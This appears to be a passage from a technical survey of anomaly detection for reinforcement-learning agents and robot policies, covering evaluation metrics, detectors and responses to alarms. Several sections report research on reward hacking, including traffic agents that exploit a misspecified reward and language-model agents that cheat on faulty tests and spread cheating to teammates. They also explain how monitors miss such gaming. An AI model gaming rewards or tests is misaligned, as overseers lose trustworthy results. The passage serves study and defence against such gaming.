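A short delay can also be misleading. For the fault tied to the main engine, CUSUM had the shortest delay of the eight detectors, 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.47. Its scores were no higher than in normal flights, so the alarms would probably have come at about the same time without a fault. Researchers can check for this by measuring how long each detector takes to raise an alarm in a normal run. Comparing delays is fair only when the detectors' thresholds give them similar false-alarm rates. In the November study, nearly all the detectors had a false-alarm rate of about 5% of normal steps.

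Mittag and colleagues also report the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps. For the stuck actuator, the kernel density score had an AUROC of 0.919, but this false-positive rate was 51%. The detector could still be useful, because the metric penalises it for missing early steps, before the jammed engine has had time to move the lander into unusual states. An operator needs only one timely alarm, and the detector's average delay at its own threshold was 45 steps.

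F1 scores depend heavily on when the fault begins. If it begins at step 166 of 500, two thirds of the steps are anomalous, and a detector that flags every step gets an F1 score of 0.80. When half the steps are anomalous, as they were on average in Haider and colleagues' tests, the same detector gets 0.67. PEDM's F1 score on HalfCheetah was 0.60, lower than either, although it ranked the steps well, with an AUROC of 0.93.

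### Choosing how severe a fault should be

A researcher can obtain almost any AUROC by adjusting the fault's strength. Scaled dynamics multiplies every change in the lander's state by a constant. PEDM's AUROC in *OOD-RL-Bench* was 0.608 when the changes were 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when they were 120% larger, which is the setting in the table above. The average over the five strengths tested is 0.791. In the November study, which also averaged over five strengths but used new policies, PEDM scored 0.790 on this anomaly. The close match may be partly luck, because the two studies used different strengths, but it suggests that the apparent fall from 0.927 comes mostly from including weaker faults.

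Researchers who choose an anomaly's strength after seeing the detector scores can unintentionally favour their own detector. For the November study, Mittag and colleagues therefore chose strengths before running any detector. They ran a pilot policy with each anomaly at many settings and measured the effect directly, for example by how far the states moved from those of the normal twin, or how often the executed action differed from the commanded one. They then picked five settings that produced roughly 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the largest effect they could achieve for that anomaly and task.

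Nasvytis and colleagues had instead set their noise levels by how much reward the agent lost. Reward is closer to what an operator cares about, but this method cannot work for edited records, because the agent never encounters the fault and its reward does not change. The November method works for both kinds of injection, but its levels are only ranks within one anomaly, so a "60%" stuck actuator may not be as harmful as "60%" sensor noise.

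Mittag and colleagues dropped a combination of task and anomaly if they could not find five usable levels, if a stronger setting had a smaller effect, or if the simulation became unstable. They also dropped faults tied to an action that the policies used on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of time steps. Of 54 combinations, 39 passed. Delayed observations failed on four of the six tasks because the effect shrank as the delay grew. One likely reason is that running robots repeat their movements. If a stride takes eight time steps, a delay of eight time steps returns nearly the same readings as no delay.

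Only the four anomalies in the study's main comparison passed on all six tasks. Mittag and colleagues had originally required six anomalies, but lowered the minimum after seeing which ones passed and before testing any detector. The averages, including ACTI's 0.958, therefore cover only the stuck actuator and three edits to stored runs, of a kind that had proved nearly trivial in the July benchmark. They exclude that benchmark's two hardest anomalies. On the tasks where harder anomalies did pass, detectors scored much lower. The best score for delayed observations was 0.73 on LunarLander and 0.72 on Breakout, and the best for a change tied to one action was 0.65 on Acrobot.

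Choosing anomaly strengths blindly made the comparison between detectors fairer, but it also selected anomalies that are easy to control. A detector's high average on the four that qualified is weak evidence of how well it would detect the others.

### Policies as the unit of replication

*OOD-RL-Bench* used 20 runs per anomaly, all with the same policy. These runs show how much the results vary from one flight to another, but not what would happen with a different policy. Another training run could produce a lander that descends more slowly or fires its engines in a different rhythm, and a detector fitted to its flights would use a different baseline.

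Suppose a detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs of one policy and 0.03 between policies. A researcher who tests one policy on 200 runs and treats the runs as independent evidence will report a standard error of 0.0035. When the result is used to estimate performance across policies, the true standard error is about 0.03, and more runs of the same policy cannot bring it below that. Splitting the 200 runs evenly across ten policies reduces it to about 0.01.

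The November study trained ten policies per task and kept all of them, however well they performed. Each policy had its own normal runs, fitted detectors and thresholds, and counted as one observation in the statistics. Some detectors' results varied considerably between policies. On HalfCheetah, the 95% interval for the Mahalanobis distance of states and actions ran from 0.80 to 0.94 even with ten policies, so a ranking from a single policy could easily have put this detector near the top or bottom.

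### Limits of matched-time comparison

A normal twin from the same seed exists only in simulation. An operator sees one run and cannot check what the score would have been without the fault. If a detector's normal scores drift, a fixed threshold must be high enough to avoid false alarms when they peak, so it may miss faults at other times. Matched-time AUROC compares only the steps after the onset, so it does not account for these missed faults.

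With live faults, the twins also diverge. Suppose a slightly weak engine makes a lander touch down 20 steps late. For those 20 steps, the faulty lander is still in the air while its twin is on the ground, so a detector that gives higher scores to flying landers will appear to detect the fault. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include such differences because the fault causes them, but a high AUROC then does not show whether the detector responded to something abnormal or to a normal part of the flight that came late.

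The simulated faults only approximate real ones. Scaled dynamics is meant to resemble a change in mass or friction, but it enlarges every change in the state, including the change in position, so the lander moves further in each step than its velocity implies. A heavier lander would not do this, so the simulated fault may be easier for a dynamics model to detect than the real one. Every fault in both studies also starts at a fixed step, so the results do not cover faults that begin in other phases, such as takeoff from rest or landing. Because the anomalies are public, researchers can tune later detectors to them, and Mittag and colleagues recommend testing on families of anomalies that a detector's designers have not used.

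The detectors in these tests also scored each run only after it had finished, so no alarm ever made an agent brake or hand over control. The monitored policy never changed either. The November study's ten policies per task could be used to test the effect of such a change by fitting a detector to one policy, running another in the same unchanged simulator, and counting the alarms. At that study's thresholds, even the original policy would trigger alarms on about 5% of steps, so only the alarms above that rate would be due to the change of policy.

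## When the agent's decisions are abnormal and its environment is not

When a taxi driver takes a detour to raise the fare, the taxi still responds normally to the steering wheel and the streets still lead to the same places. A detector that checks only transitions gives such a trip a normal score by design, as it did for the gentler steering in case B. It would also miss a robot that starts pursuing a different goal in an unchanged warehouse.

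Detecting either one requires a model of which decisions are normal. Researchers have built such models by inferring the goal behind normal behaviour, imitating that behaviour, or comparing the agent with a policy that people already trust.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2019) used this to detect anomalies in people's journeys. It inferred a reward function from normal trips and flagged new trips that earned little reward under that function.

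Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour at all, since every action is then equally good. Oh and Iyengar narrow the choice with a model in which a person takes trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$p(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau))$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training alternates between two steps. One step raises the reward of the recorded trips and lowers the reward of trips made by a simulated agent. The other trains the simulated agent to earn more of the current reward. Once its trips resemble the recorded ones, the adjustments to the reward cancel out. The detector then measures how many standard deviations the reward of a new state and action lies below the average, and flags anything more than two below.

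Oh and Iyengar learned a separate reward function for each of ten people in a collection of GPS tracks. The anomalies were mostly trips by other people, plus some odd detours labelled by hand. When 10% of the test data was anomalous, their method had an F1 score of 0.46, compared with 0.31 for the best alternative, a sequence autoencoder. But about two thirds of their method's alarms were false, and the share rose to five in six when 5% of the data was anomalous. Requiring ten versions of the reward estimate to agree before raising an alarm helped slightly.

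On taxi trips in Porto, the lead over the autoencoder was only 0.70 to 0.68. The anomalies were trips of more than 50 minutes, cut short so that they could not be identified by their length. Such trips are unusual, but a driver who takes a passenger across town is doing the job properly.

The formula above has the same weakness. Taking logarithms gives $R(\tau)=\log p(\tau)+\log Z$, so in this model a low total reward means a low probability. Suppose a driver takes one route on 90% of days and another on 10%. The inferred reward of the first route is then higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, even if the driver uses the second only when roadworks block the first. The method infers something closer to a density over trajectories than to a purpose. This density is better than one over single locations because the score also depends on where the trip began, how long it has lasted and which way the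 person is moving.

Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, included information about harm in training. They added different amounts of noise to a competent simulated driver, ranked the resulting runs from worst to best, and trained a reward function to give better runs a higher total reward. They also labelled the runs that ended in a crash or off the road, then cut these runs short at random points and kept the labels. They gave a classifier the observations, actions and inferred rewards, and it therefore had to learn which early behaviour leads to a crash.

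In a test on more than 14,000 simulated runs, anomalies included tailgating, zigzagging and sudden braking. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 and an F1 score of 0.82, against 0.69 for an isolation forest. Much of the gain probably comes from the crash labels, and collecting them requires a simulator where crashes do no harm.

Bastola and colleagues also reproduced Oh and Iyengar's method and reported an F1 score of only 0.41, which is hard to trust. Their other results imply that about 44% of the test runs were anomalous, so flagging every run would have scored 0.61. They say they searched for the threshold with the highest F1 score, and a search over the test runs should have found one that scored at least that high.

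### Imitating normal decisions

*OIL-AD* needs no simulator, rewards or crash labels, only recorded states and actions from normal runs. It trains a network to predict the action that a normal agent takes, given the recent history. Just before the network outputs probabilities, it computes a score $q(s,a)$ for each action, and the probabilities follow from

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp q(s,a')}$$

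*OIL-AD* treats these scores as estimates of how good each action is. It uses their average under the policy, $v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,q(s,a)$, as the value of the state.

Imitation alone cannot determine $v$, because adding the same number to every score in a state changes $v$ without changing any probability. A second objective therefore trains $v$ to rise during each normal run, on the reasoning that an agent gets closer to its goal as it goes. If the agent loses one point per step until it arrives, a state three steps away has a value of −3, the next has −2, and the last has −1.

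The detector then computes two features over a sliding window of recent steps:

- *Action optimality* is the gap between the scores of the actions the agent took and the best available scores. It is zero if the agent always took the best action, and negative otherwise.
- *Sequential association* is the rank correlation between $v$ and time. It is 1 if the value rises at every step, and negative if the value mostly falls.

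An isolation forest, fitted to the features of normal runs, flags unusual combinations. The table gives F1 scores for anomalies in the agents' decisions.

| Data | Abnormal decisions | OIL-AD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Flights by much less skilled agents | 0.998 | 0.964 |
| Taxis in Chengdu | Detours replacing 60% of a trip | 0.804 | 0.652 |
| Ships in the Bass Strait | Detours replacing 60% of a voyage | 0.396 | 0.313 |

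The lander has one goal and no noise in its normal data, whereas ships have many destinations and no roads to constrain their routes. About seven in ten alarms about ships were false. The researchers also tuned every method for the best F1 score, which an operator could not do without labelled anomalies.

The two features contribute more than the isolation forest. A simple static method that looks for extreme feature values scored 0.07 on the lander's raw data and 0.98 on the two features. A static detector can therefore find abnormal decisions once another method has converted them into suitable numbers. Both training objectives are also necessary. Without the rising values, the average F1 score across all the tests fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

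A ship that leaves its usual route may be avoiding a storm. *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Jeon and Kim, 2026) gave *OIL-AD* the wave height, wind speed and wind direction at each point of a voyage. Appending the weather to the input did not help. Using it to rescale the network's internal features raised the F1 score from 0.524 to 0.577 and cut the share of normal voyages that caused an alarm from 12.0% to 9.8%. Adding a mechanism that sharpens the network's choice between using and ignoring the weather when the weather is rare raised the F1 score to 0.595 and cut the share of normal voyages that caused an alarm to 9.7%.

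The test results show that knowing the weather prevents some false alarms. But they are weak evidence of how well the method would catch a real smuggler, because every anomaly was the same artificial detour, two degrees to the east regardless of the weather.

### Comparing with a trusted policy

An engineer who can run a trusted policy can see directly what it would have done in the agent's place. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) proposed this as a way to catch reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote but does badly at what they wanted.

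In one simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road so that the far more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars never joined the motorway.

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, Polynomaly, from traffic and pandemic-control simulations. The detector lets an unknown policy run, and at regular steps compares its action probabilities $P$ with the probabilities $Q$ that the trusted policy assigns in the same state. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which they define as

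$$H(P,Q)=\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ}\big)^2$$

The distance is 0 if the two policies agree completely and 1 if they have no action in common. Its average over a run gave AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.89 on five tasks. Its range over a run (the largest distance minus the smallest) gave an AUROC of 0.88 on the pandemic task, where the average gave 0.60, but only 0.57 on one of the traffic tasks. Every reported detector had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task.

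These tests were small. The pandemic task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, so reversing the order of one of the 42 pairs changes the AUROC by 0.024. The benchmark is better evidence that the problem exists than that any of these scores solves it.

Comparing actions state by state can also miss small differences whose effects accumulate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated diabetes patient. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action, called the occupancy measure and written $\mu_\pi(s,a)$. They used the difference as a penalty during training rather than as an alarm. In all four environments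 where the two approaches can differ, this penalty led to better results than a penalty on actions.

### Better policies deviate too

The occupancy measure also gives a short proof that distance from a trusted policy cannot separate good changes from bad ones. Let $R$ be the true reward, the one the designers actually care about. A policy's average true reward is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

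so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same reward. Any policy that does better than the trusted one must therefore differ from it. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on the true reward reduced the cost by more than half in traffic and by 40% in the glucose task. An alarm on any departure from the trusted policy would have gone off for both.

Laidlaw and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining reward hacking by its results. It occurs when a policy optimised for the written reward earns less true reward than the trusted policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can usually measure the true reward directly, which is why the designers wrote down a substitute.

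Distance can still provide reassurance. Let $r$ be the correlation between the written and true rewards under the trusted policy, $G$ the new policy's gain in written reward, and $D$ the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, with gains in standard deviations,

$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\Big)$$

With $r=0.6$, $G=1$ and $D=1$, the true reward must have improved by at least a third of a standard deviation. With $D=4$, the bound is −1, so the policy could be much better or much worse. If the new policy does anything that the trusted one never does, $D$ is infinite and the bound gives no information.

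Monitoring rewards instead of actions has a similar problem. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) applies an isolation forest to ten statistics of the rewards, including trends and sudden jumps. But rewards can jump suddenly either because the agent has found a way to tamper with them or because it has learned the task.

### Labelled mistakes in language-model agents

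With labelled examples of mistakes, a detector no longer has to treat rarity as a sign of error. Most work on control agents assumes that such examples are unavailable, but they are cheap to make for agents built on language models, whose runs are text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, represent a run as a task followed by repeated triples of a thought, an action and an observation, and define three types of anomaly:

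- In a *task failure*, faulty reasoning or a wrong action prevents the agent from completing the task.
- In *process inefficiency*, the agent succeeds but takes unnecessary steps, such as going round in a loop.
- In *unwarranted continuation*, the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

Liu and colleagues took successful runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks and changed one step in each, for example by inserting a wrong tool call or removing a tool the task needed. A strong language model then wrote the rest of the run. Because they chose the step, they knew where the error was. This produced 63,484 runs, half of them normal. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the labeled anomaly type in 96.2% of cases and with the labeled location in 94.5%.

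They then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to classify a run as normal or anomalous and name the first wrong step. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the same model without the training. The trained model identified the right step and its content in 54% of cases, while no untrained model exceeded 10%. The comparison included only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it does not show how a leading model would perform.

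When Liu and colleagues left the physical tasks out of the training data, detection on those tasks fell only from 0.84 to 0.83, but localisation fell from 53% to 38%. Detecting an error seems to transfer to new tasks better than locating it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in training records, where general-purpose AI agents often detected reward hacking but placed its start too early or too late.

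Liu and colleagues may have built their data in a way that makes detection easier than it would be in practice. They used a language model to write the later part of many anomalous runs but left the normal runs unchanged. A detector could partly learn to recognise that model's style, and the style changes at the same step the detector is meant to locate. Testing on errors that agents made unprompted would settle this. The labels also cover only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to create.

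### When bad behaviour becomes common

A detector without labels has the opposite problem when bad behaviour spreads. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

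Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. The share of agents that cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained an accepted cheat.

Vaid did not test anomaly detectors, but we can calculate how the spread of cheating would affect one. Suppose a detector learns what is normal from an agent's teammates and scores each choice by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the share of teammates who make it. At first, cheating scores 3.2 and honest work scores 0.04. After cheating spreads, it scores 0.06 and honest work scores 2.8, so the detector flags the few agents who still follow the rules.

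A baseline built in advance from agents working alone would not come to include the cheating, but it would also flag harmless changes like the one in case B. Filtering out rejected work is not enough either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record cheated anyway.

Comparison with a trusted policy can fail here as well. The models' weights never changed, only the record they read, so a model that rarely cheats alone would probably cheat too if given the same record. If that model were the trusted policy, the distance between the two policies would be close to zero. The trusted policy has to be trustworthy in the situations that the monitored agent reaches.

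The cheating spread only so far. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no accepted or rejected labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share of cheaters at 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

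In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on four open-weight models and found that reward hacking passed from one agent to others. It could also survive when the system combined several candidate solutions, so agreement among agents is weak evidence that a solution is free of reward hacking.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with automatic checkers, proves a more general limit. The same record of prompts, answers, checker rewards and policy updates can arise whether the answers that passed are correct or are hacks that fooled the checker. A monitor given only this record must reach the same verdict in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them. Similarly, no passive detector could find the altered road in case C. Distinguishing correct answers from hacks requires evidence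 from outside the record. For programming agents, Vaid suggests accepting code only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see.

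## Which deviations in deployment deserve an alarm

Conditions in deployment always differ from those in training. Tyres wear, loads vary and people move shelves. A detector that accumulates evidence over many steps will eventually pick up every lasting difference, however small. Suppose a change shifts the mean of one sensor reading by a hundredth of its standard deviation. If the readings are independent, the average of 160,000 of them will lie about four standard errors from the old mean, and a robot that takes ten readings a second collects that many in under five hours. A detector that flagged every difference would therefore raise alarms constantly, and more data would lead it to flag even more.

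### The generalisation-detection dilemma

Most engineers would rather have an agent that copes with new conditions than one that stops to report them. Domain randomisation trains the agent in many variations of its environment, for example with different friction or lighting. This makes the agent less sensitive to differences that do not matter for its task, as do methods that merge states with similar rewards and dynamics.

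Training an agent to generalise can remove information a monitor needs, which Müller and colleagues call the "generalisation-detection dilemma". In their example, a car that learns to drive the same way in any landscape also learns to disregard the smoke from a forest fire beside the motorway. They leave open how much the methods that improve generalisation harm detection.

This weakens detectors like MDX, which use only the information the policy network has kept. A detector fitted to the training runs has a different problem, because it treats the full range of training conditions as normal. Suppose a robot arm trained with loads of up to 5 kg is deployed at a site where it normally lifts 1 kg. The detector will accept a 4 kg load there, even if the extra weight means that something is stuck to the gripper.

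An engineer can avoid both problems by giving the detector its own network and fitting it to runs recorded at the site. That detector could detect the smoke, but it would also react to every new landscape, so someone still has to decide which differences are irrelevant. Makers of self-driving cars make some of these decisions in advance by writing an operational design domain, which specifies the conditions in which the car must be safe to operate. Müller and colleagues suspect that the best agent would act sensibly in new conditions and still report them.

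### Changes that leave performance intact

Haider and colleagues, by contrast, argued that nobody should expect an alarm for a minor change if the policy performs as well as before. This would reduce the number of alarms, but it depends on two assumptions.

Raising an alarm only when reward drops relies on two assumptions. The first is that the reward covers everything the operator cares about. A car rewarded only for reaching its destination loses no reward by driving towards a fire until the fire stops it. The second is that present performance predicts future performance. In case C of the lane example, the altered road and steering did no harm until a software update sent the vehicle off the road. A policy that compensates for a weakening motor can also earn its usual reward until the motor fails.

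Reporting everything unfamiliar can overwhelm operators with false alarms. Suppose each car in a fleet of ten meets 50 unfamiliar scenes a day, and one scene in 10,000 requires a different action. The operator would receive 500 alarms a day and a useful one about every 20 days. Müller and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because so many alarms are false.

A more practical rule is to raise an alarm when someone would act differently because of it. Smoke ahead is a reason to change the route, and a weakening motor is a reason to book a repair, but a new city may need no response. If a response causes a loss of $c$ and would prevent a loss of $L$, it is worthwhile when the probability of the preventable loss exceeds $c/L$. Suppose a collision causes a loss of 10,000 units, slowing down a loss of 1 and stopping a loss of 50, and either response would prevent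 the collision. Slowing down is then worthwhile when the probability of a collision exceeds 0.01%, and stopping when it exceeds 0.5%. This rule also requires data on what unfamiliar situations lead to, because an anomaly score does not measure the probability of a loss.

### Tests for falling reward

The most direct evidence of a harmful change is a drop in the agent's reward. Greenberg and Mannor test for this with a weighted sum that counts noisy steps less. They also worked out how much the weighting helps. For long records of independent runs, each of $T$ steps, the gain over a plain average is

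$$G^2=\frac{v\,w}{T^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of a normal run's total reward, and $w$ is the sum of all the entries in the inverse of the rewards' covariance matrix. Take a run of two uncorrelated steps whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10. Then $v=101$, $w=1.01$ and $G^2=101\times1.01/4\approx25.5$, so the plain average needs about 25 times as many runs to detect the same small drop.

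The weighted sum is designed for a drop that affects every step equally. When Greenberg and Mannor altered gravity, body mass and the penalty for movement in HalfCheetah, some changes lowered the reward fairly evenly across a run, but others lowered it mostly in certain parts. For uneven drops they propose a second test, which adjusts the rewards for their normal means and covariances, then adds up only the lowest values. Estimating the covariances takes many normal runs, though 300 gave reasonable results for HalfCheetah.

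Müller and colleagues excluded reward monitoring from their agenda because an agent in deployment often has no reward to monitor. A simulator computes the reward at every step, but measuring it in the real world may require human judgement or expensive equipment. If the reward drops only when the agent crashes, the test detects the problem too late for that run. Greenberg and Mannor themselves note that critical failures require detection within a single run.

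### A bound on the cost of a run

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts new conditions as out-of-distribution (OOD) only if they worsen the policy's performance, meaning that they raise its expected cost. Each run takes place in one environment, such as a room with obstacles or a table with an object to grasp, and has a cost between 0 and 1. For a drone that flies equally well in any light, a change of lighting is not OOD, but denser obstacles may be.

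The expected cost under training conditions is unknown, because the robot trains in only a limited number of environments, $m$. Farid and colleagues bound it with a result from learning theory. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$C_S+\sqrt{\frac{D_2+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}$$

Here $C_S$ is the average cost in the training environments. Training adjusts a probability distribution over policies, and $D_2$ measures how far the trained distribution is from one chosen before seeing the data. The detector raises an alarm when the costs after deployment are very unlikely under this bound.

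For example, suppose a robot arm fails to grasp 10% of the objects in 1,000 training environments, with $D_2=10$ and $\delta=0.01$. The square root is about 0.12, so the bound on the failure rate is 22%. If the bound holds, the probability that the first four attempts all fail is at most 0.25%, so four such failures would be good evidence of a harmful change. But if the failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, it is still below 22%, so no number of attempts will justify an alarm.

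The method's second test can confirm that performance is no worse than in training. It uses a lower bound, which subtracts the square root instead of adding it. In the example, the lower bound is below zero, so the test could never give that confirmation. With 10,000 training environments, the square root shrinks to 0.04 and both tests become useful.

Treating each run as one data point avoids the dependence between steps. Farid and colleagues tested the method on a grasping arm and a drone, in simulation and on real hardware, and detected harmful changes within a handful of runs. The method suits failures that are fairly common and do little harm, such as a dropped object. Rare accidents would require a far smaller margin, and with the same $D_2$ and $\delta$, a margin of 0.001 requires more than 17 million training environments.

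The method also needs to know the cost after every run. Farid and colleagues consider this a mild assumption for robots, because a depth sensor can measure how close a drone came to an obstacle, and a camera or force sensor can check whether an arm is holding the object. A cost based on near misses is better than one based on crashes because it provides evidence before anything breaks.

### Predicting that a robot will fail

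Other detectors look for signs of failure during a run. FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no examples of failures. SAFE, from the same year, is a single detector that works across many tasks. It is designed for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, describes a monitor called Sentinel that needs only a set of successful runs and a description of the task. One check is whether the robot's plans are consistent over time, meaning that successive chunks of planned actions mostly agree where they overlap. If one plan goes left around a cup and the next goes right, the robot may hit the cup. Sentinel compares distributions of plans, because a policy with several good options can produce very different actions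 from one moment to the next without anything being wrong. The other check uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about video of the robot, to judge whether the task is progressing.

The two checks cover different failures. A robot that keeps reaching for the wrong shelf has consistent plans, so only the progress check could catch it. *ActProbe* (2026) uses signals from the planned actions alone, and reports that their size and their consistency over time are enough to anticipate failures.

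Consistency measures the policy, so it can stay the same when the environment changes. For example, a car that drives smoothly towards a forest fire has consistent plans and is making good progress. An alarm can also come too late to help. A dropped cup is obvious on video, but by then it is already broken. *ReAP* (2026) therefore predicts the risk of an action instead of recognising failures in images.

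### From a rate per step to a rate per run

A detector's false-alarm rate per step can look low while most runs still contain a false alarm. If a detector flags a proportion $p$ of normal steps and the scores are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a run of $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

| False alarms per step | Runs of 500 steps with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 39% |
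| 0.01% | 4.9% |
| 0.002% | 1.0% |

To limit false alarms to 1% of runs, the detector can flag at most one normal step in 50,000. Even a 1% rate may be too high. If one run in 1,000 has a real fault and the detector always catches it, there will still be about ten false alarms for each real one.

Correlation between scores changes the probability of a false alarm in a run. Suppose the 500 scores in a run consist of 25 independent values, each lasting 20 steps. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the probability is then $1-0.999^{25}$, or about 2.5%, compared with 39% if all 500 scores are independent. The detector still flags the same number of steps on average, but in bursts of 20. If the correlation is unknown, the probability could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all 500 scores are identical, to 50%, if no run has more than one flagged step.

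Correlation also makes the false alarm rate per step harder to measure. Twenty normal runs contain 10,000 steps, which should include about ten false alarms at a rate of 0.1%. But if each score repeats for 20 steps, those runs contain only 500 separate scores, and there is a 61% chance that none exceeds the threshold. An engineer could then conclude that the detector never raises false alarms.

It is safer to set the false-alarm limit over whole runs, because a monitor tests repeatedly as data arrive and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Greenberg and Mannor limit the probability of a false alarm over a chosen number of runs.

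### Drift, and agents that keep learning

Normal conditions also change, so a detector's reference sometimes has to change with them. A common method is a moving average, which shifts the reference a small fraction of the way towards each new reading. For example, a detector might shift its reference 1% of the way each time and flag readings more than three standard deviations from the reference.

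If a fault suddenly moves the readings by five standard deviations, the detector flags nearly all of them at first. The gap between the readings and the reference shrinks to 1.8 standard deviations after 100 steps and 0.5 after 230, so the alarms mostly stop although the fault is still there. A slow drift may never cause a clear alarm. If the readings drift by 0.005 standard deviations per step, the reference stays about half a standard deviation behind them. The detector then flags about 0.6% of steps instead of the normal 0.3%, even when the readings have moved five standard deviations from where they started.

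Keeping a fixed copy of the original reference shows the total drift, and the moving reference still shows sudden changes. The fixed copy will eventually cause alarms about harmless drift too, so someone has to decide when to replace it. One option is to replace it only after getting evidence that performance has held up, such as from Farid and colleagues' second test. But the new reference would then also include any fault that the policy compensates for.

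An agent that keeps learning can hide a fault by adapting to it. In the lane example, suppose the steering falls to a fifth of its normal strength. The offset's variance rises from 1.33 to 5.26, and the error variance of the original dynamics model rises from 1 to 1.84. The agent then learns to steer five times as hard, which restores the offset's normal variance. The reward also returns to normal if it depends only on the offset. But the dynamics model's error variance rises further, to 6.33, because the model predicts the effect these larger corrections would have at normal steering strength.

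If the dynamics model keeps learning too, it will learn the new steering strength, and its error variance will return to 1. All three measures would then look normal although the steering is still faulty. An engineer could find the fault by comparing the updated model with a frozen copy of the original, since the estimated steering strength would be 0.2 in the updated model and 1 in the frozen copy.

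Müller and colleagues suggest using the anomaly score to decide whether an agent should keep adapting. They also distinguish passive change, which happens regardless of what the agent does, from active change, which the agent causes. As in case B, when the agent changes only its policy, a fixed dynamics model separates the two fairly well, but a detector of single states does not.

### What happens after an alarm

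Müller and colleagues mention two responses to an alarm: switching to a more conservative policy and handing control to a person. Greenberg and Mannor add retraining and stopping the agent. Each response changes the data the detector receives next.

A fallback policy can prolong the alarm that triggered it. Suppose the lane vehicle responds to an alarm by steering more gently, as in case B. A state detector that normally flags 1% of steps would then flag about 19%, even if the original alarm was false. If the vehicle returns to its usual policy only after a long period without alarms, it may stay on the fallback for a long time.

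Stopping a vehicle can clear the alarm while the fault remains, because a stationary vehicle produces almost no prediction errors. The vehicle then sets off again, and the same fault triggers another alarm. Requiring a much lower anomaly score to resume than to stop would not break this cycle, because the score falls whenever the vehicle is stationary. The vehicle needs other evidence that the problem is over, for example from an inspection or a slow test drive.

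Interventions also make it harder to tell whether the alarms were correct. If a person takes over after each of 100 alarms and no accident follows, the person may have prevented 100 accidents or none. Engineers can use a simulator to estimate what would have happened, but only if it reproduces the unfamiliar condition. The recordings also don't show what the policy would have done after each alarm, because the person was in control. A detector refitted to them would learn the combined behaviour of the policy and the person.

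How early an alarm must come also depends on the response to it. If a person needs five seconds to take over, a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres before they have control. The car can slow down by itself much sooner, so an alarm that triggers automatic slowing can come later.

### Waymo cars in closed motorway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into motorway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA) in July, lists 13 such cases on three days in April and May. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

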